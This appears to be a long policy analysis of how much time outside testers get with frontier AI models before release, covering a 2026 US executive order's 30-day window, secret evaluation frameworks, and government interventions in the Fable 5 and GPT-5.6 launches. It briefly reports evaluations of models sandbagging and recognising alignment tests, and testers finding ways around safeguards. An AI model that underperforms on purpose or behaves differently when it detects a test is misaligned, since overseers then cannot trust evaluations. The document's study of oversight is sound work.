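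If the tests reveal a problem, the developer changes the model or its safeguards, and the testers have to rerun at least some of them. The published timelines leave little time for this. In the longest case in the table, METR shared preliminary results on GPT-5 on Friday 1 August and OpenAI released the model the following Thursday, which left three full working days in between.

Testers also need time for the last step, writing up their results. UK AISI estimates that its quickest automated tests take a few days, but that the whole process takes one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. A public report adds a round of review by the developer. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information in its reports but does not let them remove unfavourable results. The public version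 can wait until after release without much harm, but the developer needs the findings earlier, while it can still act on them.

### Apollo and Claude Opus 4.6

The clearest case of too little time involves Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people who use or oversee them. Anthropic gave Apollo one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another the following Monday, and released the model on 5 February. That left Apollo at most eight working days, and it has indicated that it had less time than that.

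According to Anthropic's system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo expected that developing the experiments it needed would take "a significant amount of time". Apollo therefore decided not to give a formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model without one.

Apollo's work on a later model shows why such experiments can be slow. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when it had reason to think that a high score could block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it had recognised a test of its alignment, compared with none of the comparison samples. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, so the tester needs a new set-up that the model won't recognise, and then has to check that it works.

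Apollo's decision suggests that a short window affects some kinds of testing more than others. UK AISI tested Opus 4.6 in three working days, and CAISI tested it in a week. A team with finished tests can get useful results in a few days, but a team that discovers it needs a new experiment may have nothing it is willing to sign. The decision is not evidence about whether the model was safe, and the explanation for it doesn't give the number of days Apollo would have needed.

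A refusal like Apollo's is useful information, especially if it is public. SecureBio's policy is to publish its access window and say when it thinks its access was insufficient. If every evaluator did this, readers could tell a model that passed a thorough test from one that nobody had time to examine.

### Where "at least 20 business days" comes from

Two documents from 2025 give the same figure for testing time, 20 business days. One is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Code calls for evaluation teams to have time to design or adapt tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. For most of the serious risks it covers and most testing methods, it gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period.

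The other document is AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators. According to the standard, as quoted by miclchen, at least 20 business days "are often necessary" for the stages of an evaluation when the system is substantially new.

Both texts are less strict than people often suggest. Charnock and colleagues write that the Code requires developers to provide at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but the Code gives that figure with the words "for example" and allows less time. The figure applies to developers' own testing teams, and the Code extends the same standard of adequate time to outside testers. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, developers are exempt from outside testing if they have shown that the model is about as safe as an existing one, or if they have made reasonable efforts to find qualified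 evaluators and failed.

The second exception also mentions 20 business days, but for finding evaluators. A developer can show its effort by, for instance, keeping a public call for evaluators open that long. If it then gave the evaluators it found another 20 business days, the two periods would take eight weeks, so it would have to start looking well before the model was ready.

Neither figure comes with a published calculation that a legislator could use to check it. The figures also come from overlapping groups of people. SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and follows it, and Aidan Homewood of the research group GovAI co-wrote both AEF-1 and the paper by Charnock and colleagues. Evaluators know the work best, but they also have an interest in getting more time, so the agreement between these documents is weaker evidence than it looks.

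UK AISI's account of its own work allows a rough check on whether 20 business days is enough. It sorts its tests into three tiers and moves to a more demanding tier only when the previous one produces worrying results. The first tier consists of automated tests and takes a few days. The second adds manual work and some attacks by experts, and takes one to two weeks. The third involves full expert attacks and sometimes studies with volunteers, and takes "several weeks". Twenty business days would be comfortably enough for the first two tiers and a report. If "several" means three, all three tiers in sequence would take between four and a half and five and a half weeks, not counting the write-up. On these figures, 20 business days is reasonable for a model that raises moderate concerns but too short for one that raises serious ones. UK AISI wrote this account before February 2025 and called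 the tiers a work in progress. Since then, better tools may have shortened some steps, and models that are harder to test have probably lengthened others.

Charnock and colleagues give a similar minimum. They argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they usually can't design new methods or rerun failed tests. With more time, they can repeat tests enough to get reliable statistics. This also protects the developer, since a rushed test can overstate a danger.

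Twenty business days is four working weeks, or 26 calendar days if testing starts on a Monday and 28 if it starts on any other weekday. Two public holidays would extend it to at least 30. The table compares this with four possible window lengths, assuming that testers start on the first day and there are no public holidays.

| Window in calendar days | Working days it contains | Working days left after 20 of testing |
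|---|---|---|
| 14 | 10 | None, and testing is only half done |
| 30 | 20 to 22 | 0 to 2 |
| 45 | 31 to 33 | 11 to 13 |
| 90 | 64 or 65 | 44 or 45 |

A 14-day window is longer than most on record, but it allows only half the recommended testing time. The American order's 30-day maximum is just long enough for the testing and leaves almost no time for repairs. A 45-day window would leave about a week for the developer to fix a problem and another for testers to check the fix. A 90-day window would let testers repeat the full 20 working days of testing after a repair that took nearly five weeks.

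Charnock and colleagues also describe the drawbacks of longer windows. The developer's staff have to supervise the testers' access and answer their questions, and the release may be late. If the developer keeps improving the model during the 20 days, the testers may end up reporting on a version that differs too much from the one customers will use. The developer could freeze the model instead, but then it would hold back improvements, including safety improvements, for a month.

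How much testers learn also depends on the access and information they get, not only on the number of days. For example, seeing the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word can give testers a precise result from fewer runs. Details of the developer's own tests help them interpret what they find. Charnock and colleagues think a company that can't offer more time could partly make up for it by providing this kind of access and information. They warn, though, that testers with only a few days may be unable to use the extra information, so a rule that required deeper access without more time might achieve little.

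### Testing throughout development

Some of the trouble comes from doing all of the testing in the last weeks before a launch. UK AISI has described testing at intervals across a model's life as "a more sophisticated approach". Testers would examine a model when it first outperformed the previous best model during training, and again after major changes. The institute has also considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, earlier versions similar enough to the one the developer will release.

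There are good reasons to value early, continuing access more than a longer final window. The parties can arrange access and security once and keep the arrangement going. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, included updated answers to a questionnaire that OpenAI had already completed for an earlier METR project. Testers who see a model early have months to build the experiment that Apollo had no time for. The developer also learns of problems while it can still change the training and before it has promised a release date. Employees use a model inside the company before its release, so a test that starts just before launch comes too late for any danger that arises from that use.

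Developers have already moved some way in this direction. OpenAI reports that it has supported independent evaluations on early checkpoints since GPT-4, and argues for "sustained relationships" with testers. Its November 2026 plan to host four evaluators on its premises goes further. Such an arrangement could weaken testers' independence, since the company chooses whom to invite, and a tester who works there for months may become reluctant to criticise it or risk losing their place.

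The harder objection is that early testing can't cover everything. UK AISI says it is an open scientific question when a proxy model is "sufficiently similar" to the released model. The answer probably differs between a model's abilities and its safeguards. Testers can measure abilities on an early version with its safeguards removed, and most of their findings should still hold at launch if later training doesn't add much. Developers often add safeguards late, and testers can judge them only in the form that customers will use.

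SecureBio, for example, measured GPT-5.6 Sol's knowledge of biology before the limited release in June but tested the complete safeguards only afterwards. It found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology requests, while the best models it had tested refused more than 90%. Testers could not have measured that refusal rate on earlier checkpoints, even with months of access.

Continuous access therefore shortens the final window but doesn't replace it. Testers who have already measured a model's abilities and built the tests they need must still confirm that the final version hasn't changed much and attack its safeguards. By UK AISI's estimates, the confirmation would take one to two weeks with a report, and a standard attack on the safeguards would take about as long. The two could run at the same time, so a 14-day window might be enough if they went well. If they didn't, testers would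 still need several weeks.

It is harder to write a rule for testing that begins during training than for a final testing window, because early testing has no obvious first day. A legislature that wanted to rely on early testing would have to specify which version of the model starts the testing period and how much the developer may change that version before the period starts again.

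## What does the US thirty-day window fix, and what does it leave open?

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets a window of up to 30 days before the date a developer plans to give its model to trusted partners. Counting back from this date, which falls late in the process, avoids the problem of identifying the first day of testing. The order specifies very little else about timing.

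Section 3, which covers frontier models, gave three cabinet members 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the system. They were the Treasury secretary, the secretary of war (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA, the electronic intelligence agency) and the homeland security secretary (acting through CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency). During those 60 days, there was a 30-day maximum but no procedure to apply it to, although officials were already intervening in the releases of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

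Here is how the text of the White House order handles the seven parts of a window.

| Part of the window | What the order provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which models trigger it | The NSA director decides, using a classified test of hacking ability | The threshold, and how long a decision takes |
| What starts the clock | A count back from the planned release to partners | What happens if the plan changes |
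| Length | At most 30 days for the government | Any minimum, and the length of the partner stage |
| Stopping or extending the clock | Nothing | Whether officials can ask for more time |
| Default at expiry | Nothing | Whether the developer may go ahead |
| Power to block release | None under section 3 | Whether officials use other powers |
| Who learns the result | Developers and researchers, "as appropriate" | Whether the public learns anything |

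### Thirty days before what?

The timing clause lets developers give the government a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". Many news reports described this as 30 days before public release, which would be a much more definite rule.

The order sets no length for the partner stage, so the public could get a model weeks or months after the government does. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to its partners on 1 September. The government could have it from 2 August. If the partner stage lasted a week, the public would get the model on 8 September, 37 days after the government did. If it lasted 63 days, the time between the announcement of Project Glasswing and the launch of Fable 5, the public would get it on 3 November, 93 days after the government did.

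The text also sets no minimum length for the government's stage. A developer could give the government its model three working days before the partners got it and still comply. UK AISI had the same amount of time with Claude Opus 4.6, which is too short for most of the work evaluators describe.

The order doesn't specify what happens on day 30. The clause gives the government access to a model but doesn't require it to reach a decision, so the most natural reading is that the developer goes ahead on the planned date even if the testers haven't finished.

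The clause also depends on what developers "plan", and those plans can be delayed. If engineers find a fault on day 25 and the partner release moves back two weeks, the government might keep its access for 44 days, or it might have to give the model up at day 30 and wait. Keeping access seems more sensible, because testers would want to see the repaired version, but access could then exceed the 30-day maximum whenever a release is delayed.

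If officials kept a developer waiting until day 45, the developer could complain to the White House but couldn't sue them for breaking the order. Under section 5, a standard closing provision, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government.

### Who decides which models count

A model becomes a "covered frontier model" when its hacking ability passes a threshold. The order required officials to design a classified test of that ability and gave the director of the NSA the power to decide which models qualify. The director consults others, including the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cyber policy), the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but doesn't need their agreement. Because only hacking ability counts, a model that was very good at helping people make biological weapons but poor at breaking into computers would fall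 outside the definition.

The law firm Ropes & Gray considers it significant that an intelligence agency has this job instead of a civilian body such as NIST. Because the criteria are classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model meets them. The secrecy also means the public can't comment on the criteria, as it usually can on a federal standard. The firm also expects trouble for foreign developers, whose governments may not want them to hand models to an American intelligence agency.

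The order offers developers a partial remedy by letting them ask the government about a model that is still under development. A company that asked three months before launch and got a quick answer would lose little by not knowing the threshold. However, the order sets no deadline for the answer, and the days a developer spends waiting for it don't count towards the 30-day period. An early answer might also go out of date, because a model below the threshold in June could pass it after another two months of training.

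Choosing the partners could cause a similar delay. Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing, but under the order, developers "collaborate" with the government on the selection. The order has no procedure for resolving disagreements. If a company wants fifty partners and officials object to ten of them, the two sides must either settle the dispute before the partner stage starts or begin with a shorter list. Ropes & Gray warns that the selection could significantly affect competition, since some companies would get the best models before their rivals.

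Under the order's last clause on frontier models, nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. Officials therefore can't cite section 3 as authority for holding back a release. The clause doesn't prevent them from using powers they have from other sources, and section 5 leaves the agencies' existing legal powers unchanged.

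The disclaimer also does not prevent informal pressure. Ropes & Gray observes that when most of an industry joins a voluntary scheme, the scheme tends to become the standard for judging every company, and those that stay out may suffer. The firm's example is California's certification scheme for AI suppliers, which applies only to companies selling to the state but could shape what other customers expect.

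### From 90 days to 30

Trump was due to sign an earlier version on 21 May. According to the lobbying firm BGR, it allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. Trump rejected the draft hours before the signing, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns. The version he signed privately twelve days later allowed 30 days.

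BGR's account gives no calculation behind any of the three numbers, but the order's opening section gives reasons for both government access and a short window. In it, the administration says advanced AI creates "new national security considerations" that several agencies have to deal with together, but refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, lists more specific worries among developers, who complain that the government sets the standard for covered models and helps choose partners, and fear that the voluntary system will later become mandatory. That fear gives companies a reason to fight over the window's length even though it doesn't bind them yet. Ropes & Gray adds a concern about trade secrets, because government staff would have access to an unreleased product before even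 the developer's partners did. A shorter window reduces that exposure but doesn't remove it.

Of the three periods, only 90 days leaves much time to fix problems after a full round of testing, but it would seriously delay a developer whose competitors release new models every few months. Thirty days looks like a compromise between negotiators, and it is much closer to the industry's figure than to the draft's.

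Cooksey called the cut "a minor win for the tech industry" but thought the rest of the order was substantially the same. BGR identified only one other notable change, which routed NIST's part in the consultations through the commerce secretary. Apparently neither version set a length for the partner stage, so the long argument over the number of days concerned only the first part of the wait. If officials wanted partners to have two months, a developer could lose all the time it gained from the cut from 90 days to 30.

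### A second testing track at CAISI

The government also had arrangements outside the order for testing models before release. In May 2026, about a month before Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department announced that CAISI had made testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI action plan. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release and do related research with the companies. The announcement, as Axios described it, gave no number of days for testing before release.

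It's unclear how these agreements fit with the 30-day window. The order doesn't mention CAISI, and gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through the director of NIST. CAISI's tests could run during the same 30 days as the NSA's, which would suit developers. But if CAISI started earlier and worked at its own pace, the government as a whole could have a model for much longer than 30 days without breaking any rule.

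The two tracks also cover different models. The order's 30-day window applies only to models above the NSA's hacking threshold, whereas a developer with an agreement may have CAISI test a model well below it. A payroll company couldn't use the order to work out when such a model would be available.

These agreements are easier to change than a statute. The parties rewrote the 2024 versions after about two years, and CAISI's leadership changed too. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out as director after four days, shortly before Chris Fall took over. But the parties can also update an agreement quickly as the science changes. If testers find they need access to a different version of a model, the two parties can add that without waiting for Congress.

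### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the order's framework on time. In early August a White House official said it was complete and that talks on the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House didn't publish the framework, which may well answer questions that the order leaves open, such as whether the thirty-day window can be paused or what happens on day 30.

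Instead, it previewed the framework that month to selected technology companies. Smaller companies and open-source developers were mostly absent from those conversations, according to Semafor reporting relayed in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026). In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. The advocacy groups Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter.

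Another group, Protect Democracy, had requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act and sued to get them. In mid-September the government released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reported that officials had blacked out nearly everything of substance. The pages did show that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead counsel in the case, told Marcus that secret terms known only to a few powerful people were "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". She also expected secrecy to cause mistakes that outsiders could otherwise have caught.

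The government has grounds for keeping some of this private. The order requires the hacking test to be classified but gives no reason. The likely reasons are that a good test may contain real vulnerabilities or reveal techniques the NSA knows about, and that a developer who had seen the questions could train its model to do well on them, or just badly enough to stay under the threshold. The order also calls for protecting developers' confidential information and intellectual property, which would justify removing company details from any published records. Officials were still discussing next steps in August, so they may have thought it too early to publish.

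These are good reasons for hiding the test questions, and perhaps the exact threshold, but they do little to justify hiding the procedure. A foreign hacker gains nothing from learning whether a 30-day period can be extended, or whether the partner stage has a maximum length. The word "classified" in the order also applies to the test, not to the framework for working with developers. The White House could have published the timetable and kept the test secret.

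The coalition's main objection is that secret rules help the largest companies. Suppose two developers have equally safe models close to the threshold. One attended the preview, so it asks the NSA for a decision early and allows for the 30 days in its schedule. The other learns of the procedure a week before launch. It must either postpone for up to a month or launch without taking part, which might annoy officials who can make trouble for it.

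Part of this has a reasonable answer, which is that very few companies can build a model that passes the threshold, and officials had to discuss the framework with those companies for it to work. A start-up whose best model is two years behind won't lose sales by missing a briefing.

The answer works less well for open-source developers. They often publish a model's weights, which makes the model available to everyone at once and can't be undone. Many will have no trusted-partner stage, so the order gives them no date from which to count back the 30 days. If one of them builds a covered model, it has a greater need than OpenAI or Anthropic to know in advance what the government expects.

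### American testers first

In September it emerged that US officials also had a policy on which testers get a model first. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. UK AISI would typically have tested such models before release. But the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold them from the institute until American agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Customers already had the models when Kelly's article appeared three days after the launch.

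The report relied on unnamed sources, and neither company had replied when Kelly asked for confirmation. But a senior American official defended the request, which suggests that it was real. The official said that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

A better argument than nationality is that if a model might be dangerous, it makes sense for few people to have it until somebody has checked it, and a government may want its own agencies to go first. The order's wording may support that sequence, since it gives the government access before "other trusted partners", and the British institute could count as one of those. But the official's "every new frontier model" is broader than section 3, which offers this arrangement only for covered frontier models and only to developers that choose it.

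UK AISI estimates that a round of tests with a report takes one to two weeks. If it had to wait for a full 30 days of American testing to end, instead of testing at the same time, the developer would need 37 to 44 days before launch. A developer that didn't want to wait that long would have to leave the British tests until after release, when any serious finding would come too late to protect the first customers.

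This matters because two testing bodies may notice different things. UK AISI and CAISI, for example, both tested Claude Opus 4.5 before its release. Under the September policy, the second body's testing depends on how quickly the first finishes, and the British government has no say in that. The policy was also not in the June order, so developers could learn of this additional condition on their release dates only from officials.

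### The accord of 29 September

A week after those launches, Trump hosted the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House, where they signed a one-page agreement with him called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here means AI and is the president's preferred name for it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. Microsoft, which had made a testing agreement with CAISI in May, did not sign.

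Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised "robust internal controls". An independent outside auditor is to assess whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board is to evaluate internal and external auditors' reports. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the controls should monitor a model's abilities and alignment and stop it from hacking into other systems.

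None of these steps sets a period before release. An auditor examines a company's controls rather than its models, and could do so at any time of year. A company could pass its audit in March, release a new model in May, and keep every promise in the accord without giving anybody early access. The accord might make releases safer if it leads boards to take bad news seriously, but it doesn't help anyone predict when releases will happen.

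The accord is also hard to enforce. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball noted that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Rugaber and colleagues quote a line in the text that leaves room for later legislation, saying it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". If Congress codified only those steps, it would create a law on audits, and officials and companies would still decide the length of a pre-release window.

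The people involved disagreed about how much they had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", whereas Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also described it as a start. Trump, who had ordered a framework for examining such models four months earlier, told reporters that it was very hard for someone to come in and examine models that complex.

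Trump also said that about ten people would join a committee to oversee the whole effort, and that he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Its members include Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. This may be the committee Trump had described five days earlier. Bessent was one of the three cabinet members responsible for the August framework. Clayton's office coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, whose director decides which models the 30 days apply to.

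## What happened when the US government chose the timing?

In June 2026, while officials were still writing the framework that Trump's order called for, the US government intervened in two releases without giving either developer an end date. Anthropic's customers went without Fable 5 for 19 days, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners for 13 days.

OpenAI's 13 days were a pre-release window, because the public didn't have the model yet. Anthropic's customers temporarily lost a model they were already using, so a rule that fixed the length of pre-release windows would have covered only OpenAI's case.

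### Fable 5 before the directive

Anthropic had some reason to think that officials accepted the launch. A source close to the company said it had notified the government several times of the planned date, 9 June, and that the government had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic says that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

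Officials had told Anthropic they would treat the launch as the first trial of Trump's order, according to multiple sources cited in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Trump had signed the order seven days before the launch, too late for a 30-day review.

Testers also knew that the safeguards had gaps. On launch day, Xander Davies, who leads the UK AISI team that attacks models' safeguards, wrote that his team had found a partial way around them within hours and extended it over two more days of testing. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes his post. Anthropic had said at launch that perfect safeguards were probably impossible, so it expected people to find weaknesses. But it had no agreement with the government on how serious a weakness would have to be before officials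 stepped in.

### Friday 12 June

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found such a weakness within two days of the launch, when its researchers got Fable 5 to do some security work that the safeguards should have blocked. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter on 11 June during a White House call about something else, then spoke to Treasury Secretary Bessent. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

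Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern giving it 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a "national security threat", with no further details. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to Trump, wrote that the government had asked Dario Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that the company never refused to fix anything.

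The written directive, which is better documented, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In the directive, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement would apply "until further notice", according to the Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

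By Anthropic's account, it had a little over four hours between the first demand and a binding order. Officials would say it had most of a working day's warning. Either is very short for a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Lutnick told Anthropic how to apply for a licence but not when the restriction would end.

### What the government was worried about

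Anthropic also had trouble finding out what it needed to fix. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a copy of the letter that Reuters saw. He did not describe a particular weakness, and Anthropic inferred from conversations with officials that they were concerned about a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

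Journalists found other possible motives. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported suspicions that a Chinese organisation had already got hold of Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report on a dispute over Project Glasswing. The administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, but Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when the government asked. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

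In July, a House committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, about the reasons for the decision. Kessler replied that it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). He referred questions about that evaluation to CAISI.

Several of these concerns may have been real at once, but they call for different remedies, such as better filters for a gap in the safeguards or stricter vetting for an untrustworthy partner. A developer that doesn't know which concern is delaying its model can't estimate how long the fix will take.

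### Eighteen days of controls

By Sunday 14 June, senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington. Sacks wrote that weekend that the problem "should be easily resolved" and that the next move was Anthropic's. The company's staff met Commerce officials on Monday. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place and no clear next step.

On 18 June, Anthropic's managing director of international business told reporters in Seoul that he was very confident the models would be available again "in the coming days". Fable 5 came back 13 days later. His company was negotiating with the officials in charge, so he knew far more than any customer, but his forecast was still of little use for planning.

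Officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Anthropic had set itself the same kind of open-ended condition in the spring, when it tied a general release to better safeguards. Anthropic itself decided when it had met the spring condition, whereas Lutnick made that decision in June.

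The government first eased the restrictions on Friday 26 June, two weeks after the directive, when Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and its own foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). About 200 organisations had been in Glasswing earlier that month. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and he kept the restrictions on Fable 5.

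The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back before the one with more. This order makes sense if the main worry was who had access, because a hundred or so known organisations are much easier to watch than the general public. Anthropic itself had given Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, two months before it released Fable 5 to the public.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on Tuesday 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services got it back soon after, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to the rest of its Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad.

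In exchange for the US lifting its restrictions, Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these commitments or if circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic therefore had no assurance of how long it could keep the models on the market.

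### The repair, and whether it was needed

Anthropic's main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the ones that look dangerous. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse.

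Anthropic maintained throughout that the weakness was minor. In its tests, several less capable models could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking for an end to the restrictions.

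Administration officials, by contrast, told FOX Business that the workaround had opened up the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If so, a comparison with Haiku does not address the danger, which was what else a user could have done with the same technique. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a quick fix or a pause would have avoided the episode, and that Anthropic had been "overly confident".

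The best available evidence on the technical question favours Anthropic. The company reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. However, this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, published on the day the government lifted the controls, when both sides had reason to be polite.

It's also unclear how much of the 18 days the repair required, because Anthropic says it moved quickly but doesn't say when the new classifier was ready. If the repair took three days, most of the delay was negotiation, but if it took two weeks, a rule with a shorter limit would have brought the model back unrepaired.

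A fixed 30-day review before the launch might not have prevented any of this. Government testers had already worked on the safeguards, and outsiders found the gap within two days of public release. More testing time could have turned it up, but a public release brings in many more people with different ideas about what to try. The process lacked an agreed measure of how serious a gap has to be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have started to draft one. It would score a technique on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find.

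### GPT-5.6 and the twenty partners

OpenAI had more warning than Anthropic. It had been previewing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. OpenAI knew it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer or to limit the first group to around 20.

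The request came from two parts of the White House, the National Cyber Director's office and the science policy office. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On Wednesday 24 June, Altman told OpenAI's staff about the limited preview and spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. In a Thursday memo reported by The Information, Altman wrote that he hoped for a wider release a "couple of weeks later" if all went well.

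The preview began on Friday 26 June. OpenAI publicly promised general availability "in the coming weeks", a looser estimate than the one Altman had given his staff. The government had said it supported a broad launch soon if the extra testing raised no concerns. OpenAI couldn't promise customers a date, but it could make a reasonable guess at when the preview would end and knew what might delay it, which was more than Anthropic knew at any point in June.

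CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On Tuesday 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had cleared a broad launch. That night, OpenAI announced that it would release the model on Thursday, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The model came out that day, 13 days after the preview began. Altman's estimate had been right, but customers who needed a firm date got two days' notice.

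The government was probably not responsible for all 13 days. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) mentions the government's request, but it also attributes the phased release to the model's greater capability and the limits of OpenAI's own tests. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that human testers were due to spend two more weeks attacking the safeguards before launch. Without the government's request, OpenAI might have released the model to everyone while that work continued, or it might still have waited.

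Some of the time was clearly productive. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and called the government's technical abilities impressive, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*. OpenAI reported that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol at general release blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI had already strengthened the safeguards before the preview, so the government's review can account for only part of that improvement.

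The sequence resembles the one in Trump's order, with about a month of government involvement followed by a stage for trusted partners. If the order had been in operation and the month of previews had counted as access, OpenAI could have followed the same calendar within the 30-day limit. The 13 days that OpenAI objected to would have fallen in the partner stage, for which the order sets no time limit.

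### Who approved the customers?

Altman described a larger government role in the partner stage to employees than OpenAI did in public. He wrote in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". In its public announcement, OpenAI described officials only as receiving information, writing that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government".

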